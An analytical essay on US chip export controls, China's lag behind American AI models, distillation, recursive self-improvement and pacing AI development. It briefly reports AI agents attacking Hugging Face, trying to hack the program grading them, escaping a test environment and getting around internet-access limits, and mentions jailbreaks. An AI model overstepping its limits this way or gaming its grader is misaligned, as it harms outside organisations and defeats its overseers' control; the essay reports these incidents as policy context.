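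A lead therefore doesn't have to be any particular length to matter, because its value also depends on how much AI progress speeds up. If progress became ten times faster, a two-month lead would be worth nearly two years of progress at the ordinary pace, or about as much as a two-year lead with no speed-up.

Whether the speed-up can feed itself is partly a mathematical question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, answer it with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Their model has three main quantities:

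- *A*, algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute;
- *C*, the capabilities of AI models;
- *Ȧ*, the rate at which research improves *A*.

The training time needed to match GPT-2, for example, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure *A* rose 700-fold. If the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed, progress goes on accelerating by itself when

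ε(*A* → *Ȧ*) + ε(*A* → *C*) × ε(*C* → *Ȧ*) > 1,

where ε(*X* → *Y*) is the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X*. The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. In traditional industries it is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The product is the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make better models and better models find better algorithms. If the first term were 0.4, the loop would have to contribute more than 0.6.

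Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require an extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which measures how capable models are, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this estimate rough and think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out such an acceleration soon.

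Below the threshold, AI still helps research, but growth slows unless developers keep adding people or chips. A country that cannot get chips therefore stays at a disadvantage. Above the threshold, the first developer to cross could accelerate with the chips it already had, so crossing a few months earlier would matter much more. Even then, a shortage of human judgement, data or compute for experiments might slow research, and a compute shortage would hurt China most.

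Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become very good at optimising AI research without improving as quickly at military and economic tasks. A country could then have an enormous lead in training algorithms but only a modest lead in military and economic power.

The companies' own evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development but has not set off runaway progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and humans still supervised the work. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That same month Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.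 Both statements can be true if progress has sped up less than twofold, or too recently for the change to count as sustained, and neither supports the tenfold case.

Amodei no longer wants to let this process run freely, and his November essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. American companies that obeyed these limits would give up much of what was supposed to make their lead last, and would use the lead mainly to allow time for safety work.

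### Using an advantage before it fades

A lead in cyber operations could be useful even if it lasted only a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs with its help in one month than they had in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Those bugs will stay fixed after Chinese developers build an equally good model. An attacker with the same head start could have used the bugs to break into systems and kept its access long after the lead ended.

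A lead in cyber capability matters only if the leader has an ability that its rival lacks altogether, and has it for long enough to fix or exploit most of the software flaws it reveals. Six months is enough to fix a browser whose developers can update it quickly, but it may be far too short for power stations and hospitals that run old software. New software also brings new flaws, so an early cyber model gives its owner a real advantage, but the owner probably has to win it again with each generation of models.

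Other military uses need more time. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new capability in autonomous targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for an update to software that an army already uses, but much less so when the army has to build the drones, train people to use them and learn to trust them. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter, and complains that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it.

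To be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons, a lead would have to remove that country's ability to retaliate, or at least convince its leaders that it could. Amodei's January 2025 essay does not explain how one or two years of better AI would do this. Such a lead might if AI sped up AI research enough to compress decades of weapons development into that time, so the military argument for a decisive period largely depends on the argument about self-improvement.

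### Setting terms that others accept

The third use Anthropic sees for a lead is shaping the rules. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the world economy runs on them. More countries join the American side because its AI is better, which enlarges the market and makes American standards harder to avoid. Washington also has more leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade.

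This takes longer than a cyber operation, because customers have to build their systems around American products and governments have to write the rules down. It also requires a lead that buyers care about. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that many companies and governments might prefer a model that performs near the frontier, costs 40% less and can run on their own computers. A seller with the second-best model can win those customers no matter how long the best model stays ahead.

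The terms a leader can negotiate also depend on what the other side controls. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American weapons need, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that this was why Washington had to "tread carefully". He added that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components. The United States had better AI and far more compute than China throughout 2026, but it still negotiated over supplies.

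The early nuclear age is a discouraging precedent for using a technological lead to set international rules. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused the terms. AI might differ because it is useful in every industry, but a lead of one or two years would be shorter and less clear than the American nuclear monopoly.

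### How far behind are Chinese models?

People who say that China is six months behind usually mean that its best models perform as well as the best American ones did six months ago. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. This second gap is the one that matters for a decisive period, because it is how long only the United States has a given ability. Measuring it requires a forecast.

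ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding of a backward-looking gap between US and Chinese models of about seven months on average. It adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six.

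These estimates have changed a lot within months. Axios reported in July that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports these scores, suggests the lag could grow to nine months. Part of the change comes from a new method of calculating the index, and part from which company released a model most recently.

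*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that first-mover advantages in AI are brief, and the record so far supports this. Amodei himself put DeepSeek's V3 at 7 to 10 months behind American models in early 2025. In July 2025, CNAS (2025) expected the gap to widen as the controls took effect, but for at least a year it did not. Still, a short lead is more useful for some purposes than for others. Seven months is too short to lock in customers around the world but long enough to fix many security flaws.

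### Why is the lag so short?

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past.

A 16-fold advantage gives a lead of only thirteen months because each step in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase in training cost raises the share of a set of coding tasks that a model solves by 20 percentage points, from 20% at $1 million to 40% at $10 million and 60% at $100 million.

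IFP estimates that distillation then recovers about six and a half of the 13 months. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. The copier sends the stronger model many prompts, chosen to bring out the skills it wants, and trains on the answers. As CNAS (2026) explains, it doesn't need to steal the stronger model's weights.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, saves the copier from paying for much of the trial and error. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. A distiller can start from the finished reasoning. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test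 rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

It is uncertain how much distillation contributes. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without it, which agrees with IFP. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives Chinese developers an efficient start on reasoning but is far from the main driver of their progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that its value keeps changing. Copying Claude is most useful for skills at which Claude is unusually good, such as long coding tasks, and becomes less useful once other models have those skills.

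New defences against distillation offer a test of these estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around the defences. Distillers can also still learn from a coding model's actions, because it has to show users the files it edits and the tests it runs. If the defences hold and the lag stays near seven months through 2027, IFP's estimate for distillation was probably too high.

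Being behind also helps Chinese developers in other ways. American companies pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which sellers offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Ideas also spread when researchers publish, change jobs and talk to each other. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that such spillovers probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. In practice, Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

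Theft could have a larger and more sudden effect. A spy who copied a model's weights would close China's lag on that model at once, although China would still need chips to run it and to develop the next one. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much theft has contributed to Chinese models so far.

Rented chips, by contrast, reduce the compute gap itself. IFP's 16-fold figure already includes them, so China should be further behind without them. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has postponed releases since the United States tightened its rules on renting.

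### What a short lag says about the controls

Judging whether the controls worked requires an estimate of how far China would have lagged without them. A sceptic can cite a lag of six or seven months as proof that they failed, while CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits limits on China's compute with helping to produce a seven-month lead.

If a 16-fold gap in compute is worth 13 months, as IFP's figures suggest, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, then a doubling is worth roughly three and a quarter months. The last column assumes that distillation always recovers half the lead.

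| American advantage in compute | Lead without distillation (months) | Lead with distillation (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 8-fold | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 16-fold | 13 | 6.5 |
| 32-fold | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| 64-fold | 19.5 | 9.8 |

Suppose Chinese developers would have had half as much compute as American ones without the controls. Then the controls have lengthened the lead by about five months, from 1.6 months to 6.5. But Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If a lack of money would have held Chinese developers to an eighth of American compute anyway, the controls account for less than two months of the same observed 6.5-month lead.

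By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's target is ambitious. If nobody distils American models, a 12-month lead requires a 13-fold advantage in compute, and a 24-month lead requires about 170-fold. If distillation recovers half of the lead, even a 12-month lead requires about 170-fold. Unless AI starts to speed up research much more, blocking distillation completely would lengthen the lead as much as increasing the compute gap from 16-fold to about 256-fold.

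China's lag in a decisive period may also differ from its lag today. Chinese companies can copy only the models they can use. If an American company had AI that greatly sped up its research, it might keep that AI in-house, where outsiders could not distil it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without the derived capabilities. But secrecy would make the weights more valuable to steal, so the longer lead would depend on the company's security.

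### If China is not racing for AGI

Amodei's argument assumes that China wants to build such AI as soon as it can. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption and on putting AI into factories and other physical systems.

Even if China were not competing for the lead, the United States could still benefit from having one. A cyber weapon, for example, works just as well against a rival that never tried to build one. But export controls would add less to the lead, because China would have been behind at the frontier anyway. The controls would mainly leave China with fewer chips to run ordinary AI across its economy, and the case for doing that does not depend on there being a decisive period.

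Export controls could still serve as insurance even if Beijing is not yet racing to build AGI. If it saw American AI research accelerate, it might decide to join the race, and a country without chips would need perhaps one to two and a half years to buy them and develop a model. That delay could last longer than a short decisive period. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are already trying to build frontier models, whatever the government prefers.

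Export controls meant to help America win a race to AGI could help start that race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises American policy for assuming that whoever reached AGI first would gain "unspecified advantages". Chinese leaders may not believe in those advantages, but they can see that Washington does, which gives them a reason to pursue AGI in case Washington is right.

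### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than two decades. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic gave 2028 in a May 2026 paper. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a forecast that is also among the earlier ones, and tilmanr and Schaeffer cite its latest update as a sign that less time may remain than people thought.

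At the other end, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, whose median forecast for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The survey also used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

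If Anthropic is right, AGI will arrive while America's lead in compute is at least as large as it is now, because China's share will probably not rise before 2030. The median expert expects AGI well after the late 2030s, when China could reach parity in compute on optimistic assumptions about its industry, though parity might take much longer.

However, AGI could arrive well before or after the median date. If it is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived already, the experts' 80% and their median of 2050 imply about a 23% chance of AGI before 2038. A policy that helps only if AGI arrives early is therefore a gamble, but that chance is far too high to ignore.

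The research feedback could also begin well before AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, because AI could do most AI research without outperforming the best lawyers, accountants and teachers. So if AI research proves easier to automate than other professional work, someone who expects AGI in 2050 might still expect a decisive period in the 2030s.

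## What would the extra time be used for?

A lead over China is worth having only if somebody uses the time. The United States could use it to get further ahead, to slow down and make its AI systems safer, or to prepare society for dangerous abilities before they spread. A lead of six or seven months, roughly what the United States has now, would allow some months of safety work but probably not the one or two years that Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes to gain. It would also give defenders a little more time each time a dangerous new ability appeared, which could happen many times.

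The essayist Gwern presses people who want to win the AI race to say what they would do with a year's lead. They might just do nothing and enjoy a year of 10% economic growth until China deployed its own AGI. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there has been very little agreement on the goal of the export controls. She thinks this is partly because hurting China was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so nobody had to define success clearly.

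Using the extra time for safety conflicts with using it to stay ahead, because a developer that slows down to work on safety gives up some of its lead. In January 2025 Amodei hoped the United States could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, but by September 2026 his emphasis had shifted to using part of the lead to slow down.

### Amodei's "extra year or two"

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said the United States could not slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He added that looser chip controls would leave even less time to understand the technology (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026).

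Eight months later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies had to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

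The Anthropic co-founder wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but he does not want them to stop training models. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time, including more testing, more careful day-to-day operations and research into what happens inside models.

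Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could barely deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a month of lead is worth more once developers have models that show the problems they need to fix, so a country should save its lead until then.

Amodei proposes using chip controls to make the slowdown possible. Stan reports that in his essay he asks Washington to ban chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling and remote access. He also calls for penalties for distilling frontier models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, which quotes him as saying that a large lead gives democracies "breathing room". As Bauschard summarises it, democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they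 are ahead.

Suppose an American developer is twelve months ahead of a Chinese one, and both improve their models by 1 unit a month. The American developer stops improving its models for six months and works only on safety. The Chinese developer gains 6 units in that time, so the lead shrinks from 12 units to 6. The American developer then resumes improving its models, still six months ahead and with six months of extra safety work done. Improving its models at half speed for a year has the same result, because the American developer gains 6 units while the Chinese one gains 12.

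With a lead of only three months, the same safety work would have put the Chinese developer three months ahead. If each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, Amodei's extra year or two would use up 12 to 24 months, which is the whole lead Anthropic hopes to have by 2028. The present lead would run out a little more than halfway through the first year.

It is also unclear whether a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the safety researchers. He thinks this probably requires an agreement with China, because no plausible US lead would last that long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will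 turn out well if everyone does their job. The controls can contribute more by themselves if safety work needs less time.

### Slowing down may cost less than it seems

The example assumes that Chinese developers keep up their pace when American ones slow down. According to ChinaTalk, this is wrong, because Chinese developers owe much of their pace to following American ones and have less to gain from following when the Americans slow down. Suppose the Chinese developer's pace falls by a third during the six-month pause. It then gains 4 units instead of 6, so six months of safety work shortens the lead by four months.

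One way to slow down is to limit the resources American companies may use, such as compute. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of compute puts a developer about 3.3 months ahead. If American developers gave up half their compute, they would reach each new level of ability that much later. Their compute advantage would fall from 16-fold to 8-fold, and their lead, after distillation, would shrink by 1.6 months, from 6.5 to 4.9.

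Even on these terms, using the whole lead would provide only about 13 months of extra time, because by then American developers would have no more compute than Chinese ones. That is the low end of what Amodei wants, and it would leave no lead in reserve.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time the controls add. If, without the controls, Chinese developers would have had half as much compute as American ones, the American companies could have delayed by only 3.3 months before losing their lead. If a lack of money would have held China to an eighth of American compute anyway, they could have delayed by 9.8 months. So the controls add about three to ten months to the time available for safety work. This assumes that distillation always recovers half the lead. In a sudden pause, Chinese developers would at first have plenty of recent American work to absorb, so the first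 months of delay would probably use up more of the lead than later ones.

Companies could also keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. If they held each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would start learning from it six months later, and according to ChinaTalk the true gap might even widen. But this would do nothing about dangers that arise before release, as when agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

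### The pauses of 2026

The two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent had got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools.

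The lead over China probably played little part in these decisions. The companies were responding to their own security failures, and a company with no lead might have done the same to avoid another incident. But a lead of six or seven months let them stop for a few weeks with little risk of a Chinese developer overtaking them. OpenAI's September pause was a harder test because it had no fixed end, but the company made resuming conditional on better safeguards, not on the size of its lead.

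Anthropic already holds itself to a 14-day version of the speed limit that Amodei wants written into law, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

The US government has been less willing to use the lead to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed Amodei's proposal because he thought the United States must not lose its advantage, and that he said "whoever wins AI wins". Under a president who thinks this way, a longer lead would not necessarily produce more safety work, because the controls only make a slowdown possible and someone still has to choose it.

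### Preparing for abilities that will spread

Time can also help people outside the AI companies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged governments to put more effort into adapting to AI, to complement restrictions on what it can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between an ability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

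The buffer ends because the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, even though each new best model costs more to train than the last. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would at first have to watch a few enrichment plants, and eventually everyone with a large enough plot of land.

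So Toner would rather use the buffer than try to stop the spread for ever. Governments could prepare for cyberattacks by training the operators of power grids and water systems, and software companies could build the best models' abilities into defensive products. Governments could also prepare for engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Toner offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

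Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide availability, for instance by keeping their best models private. Evaluators can also lengthen it by spotting a dangerous ability sooner, so that work on defences starts earlier. She warns that the buffer might still be too short if several threats arrived within a few years. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

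Toner sees only a limited role for chip controls. They cannot stop someone from running a model on eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of developers who can build the huge clusters that frontier models require.

But the controls can lengthen the buffer indirectly. Some Chinese developers publish models that anyone can run, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Once a model with a dangerous ability is public, terrorists and criminals can use it too. If a Chinese developer would be the first to publish such a model, delaying that developer also delays the terrorists and criminals. By the estimates above, the controls have put Chinese models two to five months further behind, and in that case defenders get the same amount of extra time. They get no extra time if an American company publishes an equally capable model first, or if a thief leaks one.

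### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 to create a buffer of extra time, and Firefox's developers made good use of it.

Anthropic itself ended the exclusive period in June when it released Claude Fable 5, the first model in the same class that the public could use, according to The Decoder. Defenders outside the partner group therefore had about two months' warning.

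Fable 5 then went live on a Tuesday, and by Friday Anthropic had taken it offline after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The restriction came in a private letter and also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The department apparently acted because Amazon had reported "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic released newer versions of Fable later in the year.

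The US government had used an export control to extend a buffer, but that control restricted access to a model and took effect the same day. A chip control takes much longer to affect a rival's models, so it has to be in place well before anyone knows which ability will be dangerous.

Anthropic's caution could have helped only until Chinese models caught up. Kimi K3 came out just three months after Mythos Preview and performed well in general, but it may not have been as good at breaking into computers. If the usual lag held, a Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview's abilities would have been due in October or November, too soon for organisations that needed a year to replace old software.

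Governments may need even longer, and extra time helps only those who can act before it runs out. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### Many short periods instead of one

The months after April 2026 were a small decisive period, because the fixes to Firefox will outlast Anthropic's lead. More such periods are likely as models get better at biology, new kinds of cyberattack and other capabilities that could do great harm in the wrong hands.

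This weakens the argument of the sceptics, who usually assume a single critical date that comes either before or after the controls lose their effect. Suppose the controls now give defenders five extra months, that this falls to zero in equal steps over eight years, and that one dangerous ability appears each year. Defenders get five extra months to prepare for the first ability, two and a half for the fifth and less than three weeks for the eighth, for a total of 22.5 months across all eight. If only the eighth mattered, the controls would achieve almost nothing. If all eight matter, most of the benefit comes early, and estimating it doesn't require guessing the date of AGI.

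Extra months spread over eight abilities are worth less than their total suggests, because a defence that takes a year to build gains little from one more month. If China eventually ended up with more compute than it would have had without controls, Chinese developers could reach some later abilities first, and American defenders would have less warning than they otherwise would.

### American companies may use up the lead themselves

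A company can use only part of its country's lead by itself if domestic rivals are close behind. If Anthropic were twelve months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only two months ahead of OpenAI, it could pause for six months and stay ahead of China, but OpenAI would overtake it after two. Tighter chip controls would not increase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for customers and investors' money. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that every company observed would tend to preserve their current positions, which benefits the leader.

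The companies have at least agreed in public that they should slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

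But evaluators can check only whether a company is keeping its promises, and so far the promises are modest. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory of the letter who wants a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "much faster than even today's". That would limit future acceleration without slowing the current race.

A law that bound every American developer would solve the problem, because no company would fall behind another by obeying it. Amodei wants the companies to be allowed to agree on limits in the meantime, which would require an exemption from competition law, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains. Without the law or the exemption, American companies could spend much of any time the controls gain competing with each other.

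### Do the controls help or hinder a joint slowdown?

If both countries slowed down together, neither would have to use up a lead. Amodei's plan includes a joint slowdown as its last step, with four levels of cooperation ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei wants Washington to hold "the line on export controls" while it negotiates, but critics think the controls make an agreement less likely.

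Their case rests partly on how Beijing sees the controls. A joint freeze would hold China in second place, behind a lead that the United States had deliberately widened. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

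Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that fearing a race and supporting the controls "aren't really opposed", because he worried about the two countries being equally matched. Equally matched countries both have to hurry because neither can slow down first without falling behind, but a country with a clear lead can.

China might also have more reason to negotiate when it is behind. If it expects AI to greatly speed up American research, it would also expect the same lag in months to leave it much further behind in capability. A joint limit on the speed of AI development would prevent this, so China could be better off with a limit than without one, even if the limit kept it in second place. If China expects no such acceleration, or expects its own chips to close the gap, it gains more by waiting.

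A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, not when its supply of chips is cut. This suggests that sharing evidence about accidents could do more for an agreement than tighter controls. But chips still matter to the leader's safety in the meantime, because a laggard with too little compute to catch up during the pause can sprint and still fail to overtake the leader.

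The evidence on how the chip controls affect talks between the United States and China is mixed. The Brookings Institution says it has held unofficial discussions on AI and national security with Tsinghua University since 2019. The first official dialogue took place in 2024, after the controls were in force, and in September 2026, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So the controls have not prevented the two countries from talking. But a hotline requires very little of either government, and two months later Beijing threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule. There is also no good evidence that the controls led China to negotiate, since Xi's visit also dealt with tariffs and rare earths.

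Even if two governments were willing to make an agreement, each would have to check that the other was complying. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, and that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Counting chips is easier than measuring AI progress. Toner thinks that features built into chips could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though they still need much more technical work. Washington could most easily put such features in American-designed chips. The more China relies on Huawei's chips instead, the more any agreement would depend on Beijing's willingness to put the features in its own.

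## What remains of the case if no decisive period is coming?

If no decisive period is coming, the controls are worth keeping only as long as each year's benefits exceed that year's costs. The benefits are more ordinary than winning a race to AGI. China has fewer chips to run AI on and fewer to export, its army may get new AI later than it otherwise would, and other buyers get the chips that China cannot buy. In late 2026 the costs are unusually low, because chips are in such short supply that Nvidia can sell nearly every one it makes. Both the benefits and the costs will change when the shortage ends.

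### MacCarthy's argument

Mark MacCarthy thinks the costs are already too high. He defended President Trump's decision to license H200 sales in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), which appeared in February. His argument runs as follows:

1. Controls have to balance the advantage they protect against the damage they do to other American interests, such as a large share of the world chip market.
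2. If superintelligence had been close, and had needed chips that only the United States had, a delay of a few years could have given America a permanent lead. That might have justified a strict ban.
3. Superintelligence no longer looks close, because making models larger now brings only modest improvements.
4. A strict ban therefore shuts American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leaves it to Chinese chips, in return for very little.

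The claim that progress had stalled now looks wrong, if Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research Claude now leads are even roughly right. But superintelligence could be far off even if progress never stalls, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey does not expect AGI until 2050. So the rest of his argument needs an answer that doesn't depend on AI progress having sped up.

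This argument removes one very large benefit, the chance of a permanent lead, but doesn't show that the remaining benefits are smaller than the drawbacks. MacCarthy also expects future progress to come from useful applications, which need chips to run. If he is right, a country short of chips will get less out of AI even when its models are as good as anyone's.

He also argues that the controls do not work very well, citing GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that he says matches American coding tools and relies entirely on Chinese chips. This is in some tension with his worry about lost sales, because better Chinese chips would reduce both the effect of the controls and the amount Nvidia could sell in China if the controls were lifted.

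Some people instead think the case for keeping the chip controls is stronger if superintelligence is far off. The Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler concedes this for a superintelligence a century away, despite being inclined to oppose the controls either way.

### Four futures without superintelligence

MacCarthy borrowed the question about superintelligence from Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan, who set out the aim of the controls in 2022, called the H200 decision "nuts". His co-author, Tal Feldman, is a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. They ask two more questions that MacCarthy leaves out, and the answers matter a good deal for the controls:

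- Will AI advance to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it reaches limits for a while and is much better at some tasks than others?
- Is it hard or easy to catch up with someone else's breakthrough?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI widely and copying advances later?

Two answers to each question make eight possible futures, four of them without superintelligence.

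| Catching up is | China is | What the United States should concentrate on | What Sullivan and Feldman conclude about export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | A long innovation race and early, wide use of AI | Still valuable for slowing China, if they do not hinder American sales abroad |
| Hard | Not racing | Safety, useful applications and bringing partners into the American system | No conclusion |
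| Easy | Racing | Spreading American systems faster than China spreads its own | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |
| Easy | Not racing | Becoming the default supplier, as in the contest over 5G networks | No conclusion |

Two cases are missing from the last column. If catching up is hard and China isn't racing, chip controls hold back a frontier effort that China is barely making. They still leave China with fewer chips for applications, but the American lead is comfortable anyway, so even moderate downsides could outweigh that benefit. If catching up is easy and China isn't racing, the case for controls is weakest, because the countries are competing for market share, and the US loses a little of it with each chip Nvidia can't sell.

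So export controls could still be justified without superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman would keep them in at least one of these four futures, and the real world partly resembles that one. DeepSeek and Moonshot are trying to build frontier models, even if Beijing puts more weight on adoption. Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, which suggests that catching up is easy, but the small gap may depend heavily on distillation.

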